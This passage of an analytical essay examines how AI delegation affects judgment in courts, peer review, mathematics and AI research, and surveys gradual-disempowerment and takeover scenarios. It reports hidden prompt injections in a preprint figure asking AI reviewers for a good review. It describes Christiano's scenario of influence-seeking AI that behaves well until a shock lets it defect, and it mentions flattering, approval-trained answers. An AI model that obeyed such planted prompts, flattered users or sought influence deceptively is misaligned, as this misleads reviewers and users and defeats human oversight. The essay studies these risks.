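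Two construction firms with a modest dispute might reasonably prefer this to months of expensive argument. Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard, because they know the facts better than any reviewer. But the service saves money only if the human arbitrator spends much less time on the case than she would have spent deciding it alone, and if she spends too little, she won't find a mistake in the reasoning. If she usually accepts the draft, the parties have delegated the decision to the AI, even though she signs it.

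Appeals offer less protection in arbitration than in court. American judges can set aside an arbitrator's decision for reasons such as corruption or bias, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator's review may therefore be the last by anyone with the power to change the decision.

In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an invented war crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 American federal judges. Those researchers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent (earlier court decisions) supported the lower court's ruling. The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

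Some people would conclude the model was the better judge, because it applied the law without favouritism. Others would say experienced judges have learned when a rule produces an unjust result. The experiment can't settle this, and a single invented appeal is weak evidence about ordinary cases. But it shows that replacing judges with AI could change what courts value, even if the AI made no legal errors. A court that measured quality by agreement with precedent would count that change as an improvement.

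### What judges did with risk scores

Judges had advice from algorithms long before they had chatbots. Criminal risk scores use facts such as a defendant's age and past convictions to estimate how likely he is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's judges changed how they set bail after risk scores were introduced, but released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits. The scores lost influence over time, when they should have gained it if people simply drifted into accepting a machine's advice.

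In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they appeared to use the scores less over time. They also often departed from the scores when the defendant was young. The algorithm gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The judges could see that predicting whether someone would reoffend was different from deciding their sentence.

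This is the opposite of what happened at the clinic. The institution formally adopted the system and kept it, but the judges went on using their own judgment. This is some of the best evidence that delegation doesn't have to keep growing once it begins. It doesn't show that the judges decided well, though. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and part of the reason was that judges departed from them.

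Risk scores made decisions harder to understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score, provided that it did not determine the sentence. Judges could ignore the score, but they couldn't find out exactly how it was calculated because the company kept the formula a trade secret.

Modern AI may be harder for judges to ignore than a risk score, because it can draft a whole opinion. A judge who disagrees with a score can set it aside and decide as she usually does, since she has to write the decision herself anyway. To reject a draft, she has to replace several pages of fluent reasoning with her own. When she is short of time, accepting the draft lets her finish the case.

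### How young lawyers learn

New lawyers traditionally learn by searching for cases, reviewing documents and writing first drafts that a senior colleague corrects. AI can now do much of this work, and clients don't like paying for a beginner to do it slowly. A law firm that gives the work to AI can therefore cut its prices without lowering the quality of what it delivers this year.

The evidence so far is mostly about what young lawyers can do with AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used AI for realistic legal tasks generally worked faster and often produced better work than those without it. They used AI during the assessment, so the trial didn't measure what they had learned. The experiments on early-career programmers suggest that how much the students learned could depend on whether they asked the AI for explanations or for finished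 work.

Firms might replace the old training with something better. A junior lawyer who no longer spends weeks reviewing documents could meet clients and attend hearings earlier. But if she only checks that the AI's citations exist, she will learn much less, because checking citations doesn't require her to decide which argument is worth making. A firm, like a clinic, suffers only part of the harm if it trains its juniors badly.

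Courts have a direct interest in how lawyers are trained, because some of those lawyers become judges. American federal judges usually have decades of legal experience, so a decline in training that began today might not affect the federal courts until the 2040s. Brazil chooses most of its judges by competitive examination and requires only three years of legal work, so it could see the effect much sooner. A judge who had never learned to research a legal question unaided would struggle to check an AI's answer.

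### How far appeals protect human judgment

Appeals are the strongest reason to expect law to resist a passive loss of control, but they work only when somebody notices an error and can afford to challenge it. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. If the losing side appeals in half of those 20 cases, and the higher court recognises 80% of the errors, it will correct eight. If the losing side appeals in only two, the higher court can correct at most two, even if it recognises every error.

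AI could raise or lower these numbers. A fluent opinion drafted with AI may persuade a losing party that she has no grounds for appeal. But a person who can't afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to look for mistakes in the ruling, and some of the mistakes it finds will be real. Higher courts would then correct more errors, at least until they too had more appeals than they could handle.

The evidence so far supports the pessimistic argument about the pressure on courts, but the argument's claims about how that pressure affects judges are mostly unproven. Self-represented filings have grown quickly, there is more to read in each case, and courts and lawyers have good reasons to adopt AI. But many American judges barely use it, opposing lawyers caught the bad orders of 2025, and judges in two states gradually paid less attention to risk scores. There also seem to be no legal studies like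 the colonoscopy studies, which tested professionals without AI after they had grown used to it, so judges' unassisted performance could have begun to decline without anyone measuring it.

If control of the courts does move away from human judgment, the change may appear in federal courts last. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American cases, and many of those are debt claims that companies win by default because the defendant never responds. In these cases, no opposing lawyer is there to spot an invented citation, the judge may have only minutes to look at the papers, and the defendant is unlikely to appeal.

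## What has happened to judgment in science?

In science, other scientists check for mistakes, as an opposing lawyer does in court. Before publishing a paper, an editor usually sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who look for errors and advise on whether to accept it. These peer reviewers are mostly anonymous and unpaid, and they rarely face consequences if they miss an error.

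A scientist's career depends on publishing papers that other people cite. Science also needs those papers to be right, and needs people to work on different questions. These interests often coincide, because scientists get credit for findings that are new and true. AI can bring them into conflict by making papers quicker to write but no quicker to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI lets a researcher turn a minor result into a manuscript in ten hours, and that four reviewers then spend four hours each on it. Even if the manuscript will probably be rejected, he has good reason to submit it, because he spends only his own ten hours on it, not the reviewers' 16.

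### More papers, closer together

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a conflict in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise research that used AI from titles and abstracts, and it identified about 311,000 papers. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 when checked against experts' labels, on a standard measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

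Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.4 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The region that a sample of papers covered was typically 4.6% smaller in diameter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were following the same popular work without taking much notice of each other.

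The most likely reason is that some areas have more data than others. AI was most common in areas that already had plenty of data, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference to how much AI was used. A scientist who wants to use AI therefore has a reason to avoid questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, even if those questions matter more.

AI may not be the reason its users publish more, since ambitious scientists at rich universities may have adopted it first and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The result on topics compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science now covers a narrower range of topics than it used to. Fewer than 1% of the papers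 used AI, which is too few to have narrowed science much. And if AI users publish three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even though their papers are closer together in subject.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI tended to be more novel as well as more cited, though much depended on how scientists used it. Both findings can be true, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still belong to a crowded area of research.

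The staffing difference in Hao and colleagues' study may be its most worrying finding for human judgment. Teams that used AI had an average of 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 in other teams. The gap was smaller for established scientists, at 3.6 compared with 4.0. Fewer places for beginners could later leave a field with too few people who can judge its results. But junior scientists who used AI were also more likely to go on to lead a project, so the smaller teams did not obviously harm those who joined them.

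### When good writing stops being a clue

Editors can't read every manuscript with equal care, and polished writing used to help them guess which ones deserved it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still helps. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

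To find papers written with AI, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They then looked for the same pattern in newer abstracts and counted each scientist as an AI user from their first matching abstract. Compared with similar scientists who had not adopted AI, users then posted 36% more papers in an archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in one for biology, and 60% more in one for the social sciences and humanities.

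The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted up to 89% more. Many of them had presumably lost a lot of time to writing in a second language. Science benefits if they can spend that time on research, and a journal that banned AI writing would put them back at a disadvantage.

Among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the opposite was true of papers written with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

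The method probably affects the estimates of output. A scientist who has a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so some of the apparent gain from AI may come from productive scientists being flagged more often. The detector also misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Those who leave ornate AI prose untouched may also be careless researchers, which could explain the reversal even if AI didn't make their work worse. Whichever explanation is right, editors who used good prose to decide quickly what to read closely can no longer rely on it.

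Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation or university, which would undo some of the benefit outsiders gained from AI. But AI users cited books more often, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and less famous, so AI had apparently not confined them to the best-known work.

### Peer review under strain

The increase in submissions came first at AI research conferences. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. To handle them, the organisers recruited over 28,000 reviewers and senior committee members, nearly three times the previous number. That was enough people in number, but many of the new recruits may have had little experience.

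At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of more than four each. If a careful review takes four hours, the average reviewer's share is about two days of unpaid work. A language model can produce a plausible review in minutes, and an editor may not be able to tell it from a careful one without reading the paper herself. Bastani and Cachon found the same problem with paying people to check AI, but most reviewers aren't paid.

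Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the ICLR reviews in full, or about 16,000. To check how often the software mislabels human writing, the company ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was available. It marked none of them as fully AI-written, out of more than 10,000 according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

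The software raised no false alarms in 10,000 reviews. If its false alarm rate were higher than about 1 in 3,300, the chance of that result would be below 5%. At a rate of 1 in 3,300, it would wrongly flag about 23 of ICLR's 76,000 reviews. False alarms therefore can't explain the 16,000 it flagged, unless people's own writing has changed a lot since 2022, perhaps because they read so much AI text.

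The 21% estimate is about who wrote the words, and the share of reviewers who delegated their judgment could be higher or lower. One reviewer might have studied the manuscript for hours and then asked AI to turn her notes into paragraphs. Another might have asked AI for its opinion and rewritten it in his own words, which the software could miss.

ICLR's rules allow for this difference. According to ICLR's response to complaints about AI-written reviews, authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for what it produced. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, when both marked a review as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then judged the quality of the review. Reviewers they repeatedly flag for poor work will lose their place in the pool.

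This rule is sensible because it penalises bad reviews, which a detector can't identify. But it leaves the work of identifying them to area chairs, who were already busy, and somebody has to read the proof to notice that a fluent review has misunderstood it.

Invented references were easier to deal with. The organisers searched for every cited work in databases and online, then had at least three people check each flagged paper. They rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. Journals have been less strict. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* covers an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that about one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

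### An official AI reviewer

AAAI tried giving AI an open role in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers produced one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system checked each paper in five stages, including whether the mathematics was correct and whether the experiments were well chosen, then criticised and revised its own review. All the reviews were ready within a day, and OpenAI covered the cost of less than $1 per paper. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

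The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for spotting technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors themselves and gave too much weight to minor issues. About 47% of the committee members agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

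The survey is good evidence that researchers found the reviews useful, but weaker evidence that the criticisms were correct, because people chose whether to respond and nobody checked their opinions against an independent list of each paper's faults. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers in which they had inserted errors, but they compared it with a simpler AI reviewer, so the test can't show whether the system would do better than a human reviewer.

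Only 14% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 56% said it had not. This suggests that they kept their own judgment, although people don't always notice when advice has swayed them. The trial also kept the human reviewers, who would catch what the AI missed. An organiser short of reviewers next year could save thousands of hours by replacing one of the human reviewers with a $1 AI review. The trial doesn't show that this would be safe, but its popularity would make the change easier to defend. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites another trial of AI-assisted reviewing at NeurIPS, which is also a large AI conference.

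Some authors now write for AI readers. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a hidden instruction in a figure of one preprint that asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a person would hardly see it, but a language model might follow it. The publisher retracted the final paper. Organisers can also hide instructions, such as one to include an odd phrase in the review, to catch reviewers who leave the work to AI. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a report of hidden prompts catching AI-written reviews at a conference.

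Honest authors may also adapt to AI reviewers. Anyone can ask a model to criticise a draft and keep revising until it finds no more problems, which will often improve the paper. But if AI reviewers focus on minor issues, authors will spend their time on them too. And if authors and reviewers use the same model, it will miss the same errors in review that it missed in the draft.

### Limits on applications

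Research funders face the same flood, since experts have to read long grant applications. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, said it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and NIH suspected that AI tools made such numbers possible. The agency also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas.

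NIH can enforce the limit of six applications without knowing who wrote them, but to enforce the second rule it has to find out. Because the limit applies to everyone, it also solves the problem of rivals who would each submit fewer applications only if the others did. A researcher with ten possible projects now has to decide which six are best, so some of the judging goes back to the person who knows the projects most thoroughly.

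A limit of six applications a year stops only extreme cases. Few researchers had been submitting more than that, and if the typical applicant went from one a year to three, NIH would have three times as much to read without anyone breaking the rule. Even so, NIH responded quickly to a problem that individual applicants had no reason to solve. Conferences could also limit how many papers each author may submit.

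### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics should be the easiest science in which to rely on AI safely, because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. In the checking inequality, this reduces the effort of a review to almost zero and raises the share of logical errors it catches to almost 100%. A mathematician can distrust an AI completely and still accept a proof it wrote once the kernel has checked it.

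On 6 October 2026, OpenAI tested this on a large scale by publishing 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

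Humans need to check the other results. If those make up 58% of the 372 groups, and an expert needs two weeks for each (an assumed but reasonable figure), checking them would take one person more than eight years. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of AI proofs, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Errors appeared within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 others. The company credits its own audit with finding the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae reports that outside experts found it. Most of the checking had not yet happened, so three withdrawals out of 722 may understate the number of serious errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician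 at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors that may be serious.

A Lean proof also leaves things for people to check, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three. The author may have added an axiom that assumes part of what needed proving. A file may contain a placeholder, called "sorry", where a step is missing. Software can detect both. The formal statement may also differ from the one people had in mind, and only somebody who understands the mathematics can tell.

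In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. The proof has no errors, but a reader who took it to be about ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

OpenAI's most famous result contains a subtler mismatch. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that OpenAI's paper claims more than the Lean code proves in at least one place, so the code can't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to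 mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, mathematicians can be confident that the problem is solved but cannot trust the explanation written for them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two months later, mathematicians were still trying to understand the solution.

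### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

A proof may be useful for some purposes even if nobody understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work. But nobody had verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). An error in it could spread to his results, as the wrong sign spread to two other manuscripts.

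Lean could remove that risk but not the loss of understanding. Mathematicians often value a proof because its method works on other problems, and they can't learn the method from a proof that nobody can follow. In the knowledge-collapse model, AI that adds reliable results can keep shared knowledge from vanishing. But those results are less useful than that suggests if people can't tell which ones apply to their problem.

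Some of the manuscripts were very hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Others were better, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work more carefully than before. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. The next model may explain its results more clearly.

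People must also decide whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal proof. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. If so, OpenAI had let the model decide part of what to study, and no proof checker can assess that choice.

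Outsiders can exercise this judgment only if they see the work. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Waiting for them to be convinced is more careful than publishing at once, but outside mathematicians cannot judge the claim until the physicists release the proof.

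Mathematicians have started to resist. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton said it did not endorse companies testing closed models on advanced open problems. It feared a two-tier field in which companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would protect the members' own practice, but it would remove some of the people best able to find the errors.

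### AI that does AI research

AI companies are also delegating their own research to AI, and most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work.

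The code figure is a poor measure of lost judgment. A researcher who decides what to test, has Claude write the program, and understands the result has delegated typing and some engineering. The 26% is a better measure because leading a project involves choosing what to do next. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the same blind spots could affect both the research and the rating. The company may also benefit commercially from a high number. Even an accurate rating would not show whether the supervisors could spot a badly chosen experiment, or whether they mostly approved what Claude proposed.

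An independent test had less impressive results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers intended for NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

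Two studies are too few to estimate how often AI research fails, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. The results also don't contradict Anthropic's, because Claude may do well on company projects where colleagues have already narrowed the question and built the tools, but badly when it has to decide what would count as a convincing answer. The test does suggest that agents can carry out every technical step of a study and still produce research that experts won't accept.

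Those experts had already worked on the same questions themselves, which a supervisor may not have done. A young researcher who has only ever supervised AI projects would find it harder to say what was wrong with the two rejected studies. We could learn more about control from Anthropic's 26% if we also knew how often supervisors rejected or redirected Claude's work, and whether they could recognise a bad study when Claude presented it as a good one.

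## Do separate losses add up to a loss of control over society?

Local losses of control become a loss for society only when people outside the affected institutions can no longer correct the mistakes either. If one company's supervisors can no longer recognise a bad study by Claude, researchers elsewhere may still point out its faults. Similarly, a clinic can consult a teaching hospital, and a litigant can appeal to a higher court.

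Whether institutions lose a skill together depends largely on whether they lose it for the same reason. Suppose ten institutions each have a 30% chance of losing a skill, and any that keep it could help the others recover it. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is about six in a million. If all ten buy the same AI system and stop training people in the same years, the chance is close to 30%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become correlated in this way when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. They also point out that every step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence.

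### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect the losses to coincide. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumers' choices, and their need for human labour and thought.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
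4. AI may win important roles from people partly because it follows instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the system serve people worse still.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same. Rich companies, for example, have long influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

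The first claim is that although economies and governments have produced wars and pollution, people have also become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. Someone who thinks worse of the overall record of existing institutions can still accept the rest of the argument, which requires only that institutions would treat people worse if they no longer needed them.

*Position* (2025), the machine-learning conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, distinguishes two ways people influence institutions. People do it deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because an institution that needs their participation has to take some account of what they want. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, but the argument depends most on the second, because no law protects it and few people notice it.

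### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

An employer that mistreats its staff risks a strike. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, and an official who plans something illegal needs clerks who won't tell a newspaper. Ordinary people can obstruct an institution in these ways even if nobody gave them the right to. An AI workforce would do so only if somebody had designed it to refuse such orders.

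David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a historical version of this case in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He calls liberal democracy an aberration that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states economically and militarily. Some of the history fits. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war in which it had needed them as soldiers and factory workers. But the Soviet Union also needed educated workers and a huge army, and its citizens had very little say. A state's need for people may help them win power, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

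Retired people are a better test, because they are a group whose labour nobody needs. They do fairly well in rich democracies, where governments pay them pensions and politicians court them because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. It is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works, because today's workers have their own reasons to support pensions. They have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and people of working age also run the treasury that pays the pensions.

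Oil-producing countries are another rough comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens, and many such governments are autocratic. Political scientists disagree about how much of this pattern oil explains. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so if AI had a similar effect, countries with strong institutions would probably keep them longest. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, courts and army, so there is no example yet of a government that can do without them.

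The central claim is therefore plausible as a tendency. No direct evidence supports or contradicts the stronger version, that votes and property would fail if human labour were no longer needed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, although they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need.

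An example with invented figures shows how people could grow richer and still end up with less of something they need. Suppose people spend $90 of every $100 in an economy, and organisations run by AI spend the other $10 for their own purposes. The economy then grows 18-fold, to $1,800, of which people spend $180. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to 10%. If everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people's share of the land also falls from 90% to 10%. People then have more of the goods that machines can produce, but much less of the things that nobody can produce, including some they need to live, such as farmland.

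The example assumes that an AI-run organisation can spend money for its own purposes. At present such organisations have human owners, so their spending power ultimately belongs to people. One of the main disputes is whether the owners can keep that power.

### How a loss in one place could spread

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers become richer and gain political influence. Governments write rules that suit the companies they depend on. Machines also produce more of what people read and watch, which changes culture and affects what people buy and how they vote.

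The best-supported link is the influence of money on politics, since companies influenced governments long before AI existed. AI developers are trying to do so now, but wealthy companies don't always get what they want. American officials, for example, responded with hostility to the developers' request for an antitrust exemption.

There is also good evidence that AI use in one place puts pressure on institutions elsewhere, since AI-written complaints have added to the work of courts and AI-written papers to the work of conferences. But an institution can come under more pressure without people losing control of it.

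The link between lost jobs and lost political influence is conjecture. Employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but nobody has shown that the young people who missed out on those jobs now have less say in politics. They may have more if frustration makes them vote.

The cultural link is more speculative still. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes, disagrees with much of the paper but accepts an important point: societies have had to keep customs that leave people alive and able to work, because a society that abandoned them would have failed. If machines did the work, a culture that was bad for people could last much longer. The argument is sensible, but so far the evidence covers only its first steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots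 that could not speak. People who love their machines might one day defend them politically, but the experiment is far from showing that.

Even if all these links exist, the losses may stay small. Suppose that people lose some influence over the economy, which weakens their influence over politics and culture, and that this returns to cost them a further fraction *g* of the original loss. Each round adds *g* times the one before, so for *g* below 1 the total is

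1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

times the original loss. If *g* is 0.5, the loss doubles. If *g* is 0.9, it grows tenfold. At 1 or more, it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The case for gradual disempowerment therefore requires strong feedback, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that neglect long-term dangers to deal with visible crises, delegate more to AI, and lose the experts who could have objected. After 15 to 20 years, human capacity falls too low to recover. With the usual safeguards, this takes 25 to 35 years. The figures come from equations Sahoo chose and use no data on real governments, so they don't show how long a real government would take to reach that point.

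### Four accounts of what finally goes wrong

Other writers described similar processes before 2025, but they disagree about the outcome. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. An investor can see her wealth on paper more easily than her actual control over resources. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is much better at pursuing goals that give a quick, measurable result. Christiano expects people to correct the worst mismatches between what is measured and what they want for a while. Eventually, he expects, the corrections will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand those over to trial and error as well. There may never be a moment when everybody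 agrees that something has gone wrong.

The medical program that used patients' costs to measure how ill they were is an example of the basic problem, but researchers found that fault and showed how to correct it. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that Christiano's version assumes AI favours easily measured goals much more strongly than people and human institutions do. This was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now, since a language model can follow a vague request that nobody has turned into a number. However, developers still train these models partly on people's approval, which is also a measure and can differ from what is good for the user, since a flattering answer may score well.

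Christiano also describes how control could be lost suddenly. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and those systems would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make several automated systems fail at once. Their failures would disrupt other systems, and the influence-seeking ones would stop cooperating because they had more to gain in the aftermath. People could recover if they were still able to manage without AI, but by then they would have lost that ability. Christiano adds that if society handles small failures well, it may never have a medium-sized one that serves as a warning.

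The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares competition to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which people or organisations carry out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and writes under the username tkgilbert, argues that a market's structure can explain such an outcome better than any one firm's decisions.

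Critch illustrates this with a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. In one version, AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies and avoid losing them as customers. In all three, goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers are worse off, while board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Finally, the companies use up farmland, water and other things that people need and machines don't. Stopping any one of these companies would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place.

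Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, calls her version "accumulative" risk. According to Jedlička's summary, she expects many lesser harms to weaken society until they converge and society collapses. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. People might survive each one alone, but each leaves society less able to withstand the next.

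| Account | What drives the loss | What finally goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Institutions stop serving people, possibly without any crisis |
| Christiano, gradual version | AI pursues whatever is easy to measure | Human reasoning can no longer change society's direction |
| Christiano, sudden version | Influence-seeking systems become widespread | A shock sets off failures from which people can't recover |
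| Critch | Companies compete to produce more | Automated companies use up what people need to live |
| Kasirzadeh | Separate harms weaken society | The harms converge and society collapses |

The accounts also imply different remedies. Christiano says both of his endings result from developers failing to make AI systems try to do what their users want, so succeeding at that would largely prevent them. Critch values this work but also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. Hendrycks's argument about competition is closest to Critch's. If Kasirzadeh is right, a society could protect itself by repairing each kind of damage before the next arrives. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could happen even if AI systems faithfully follow instructions, which makes their account the closest to a passive loss of control.

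### Would people accept it?

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers.

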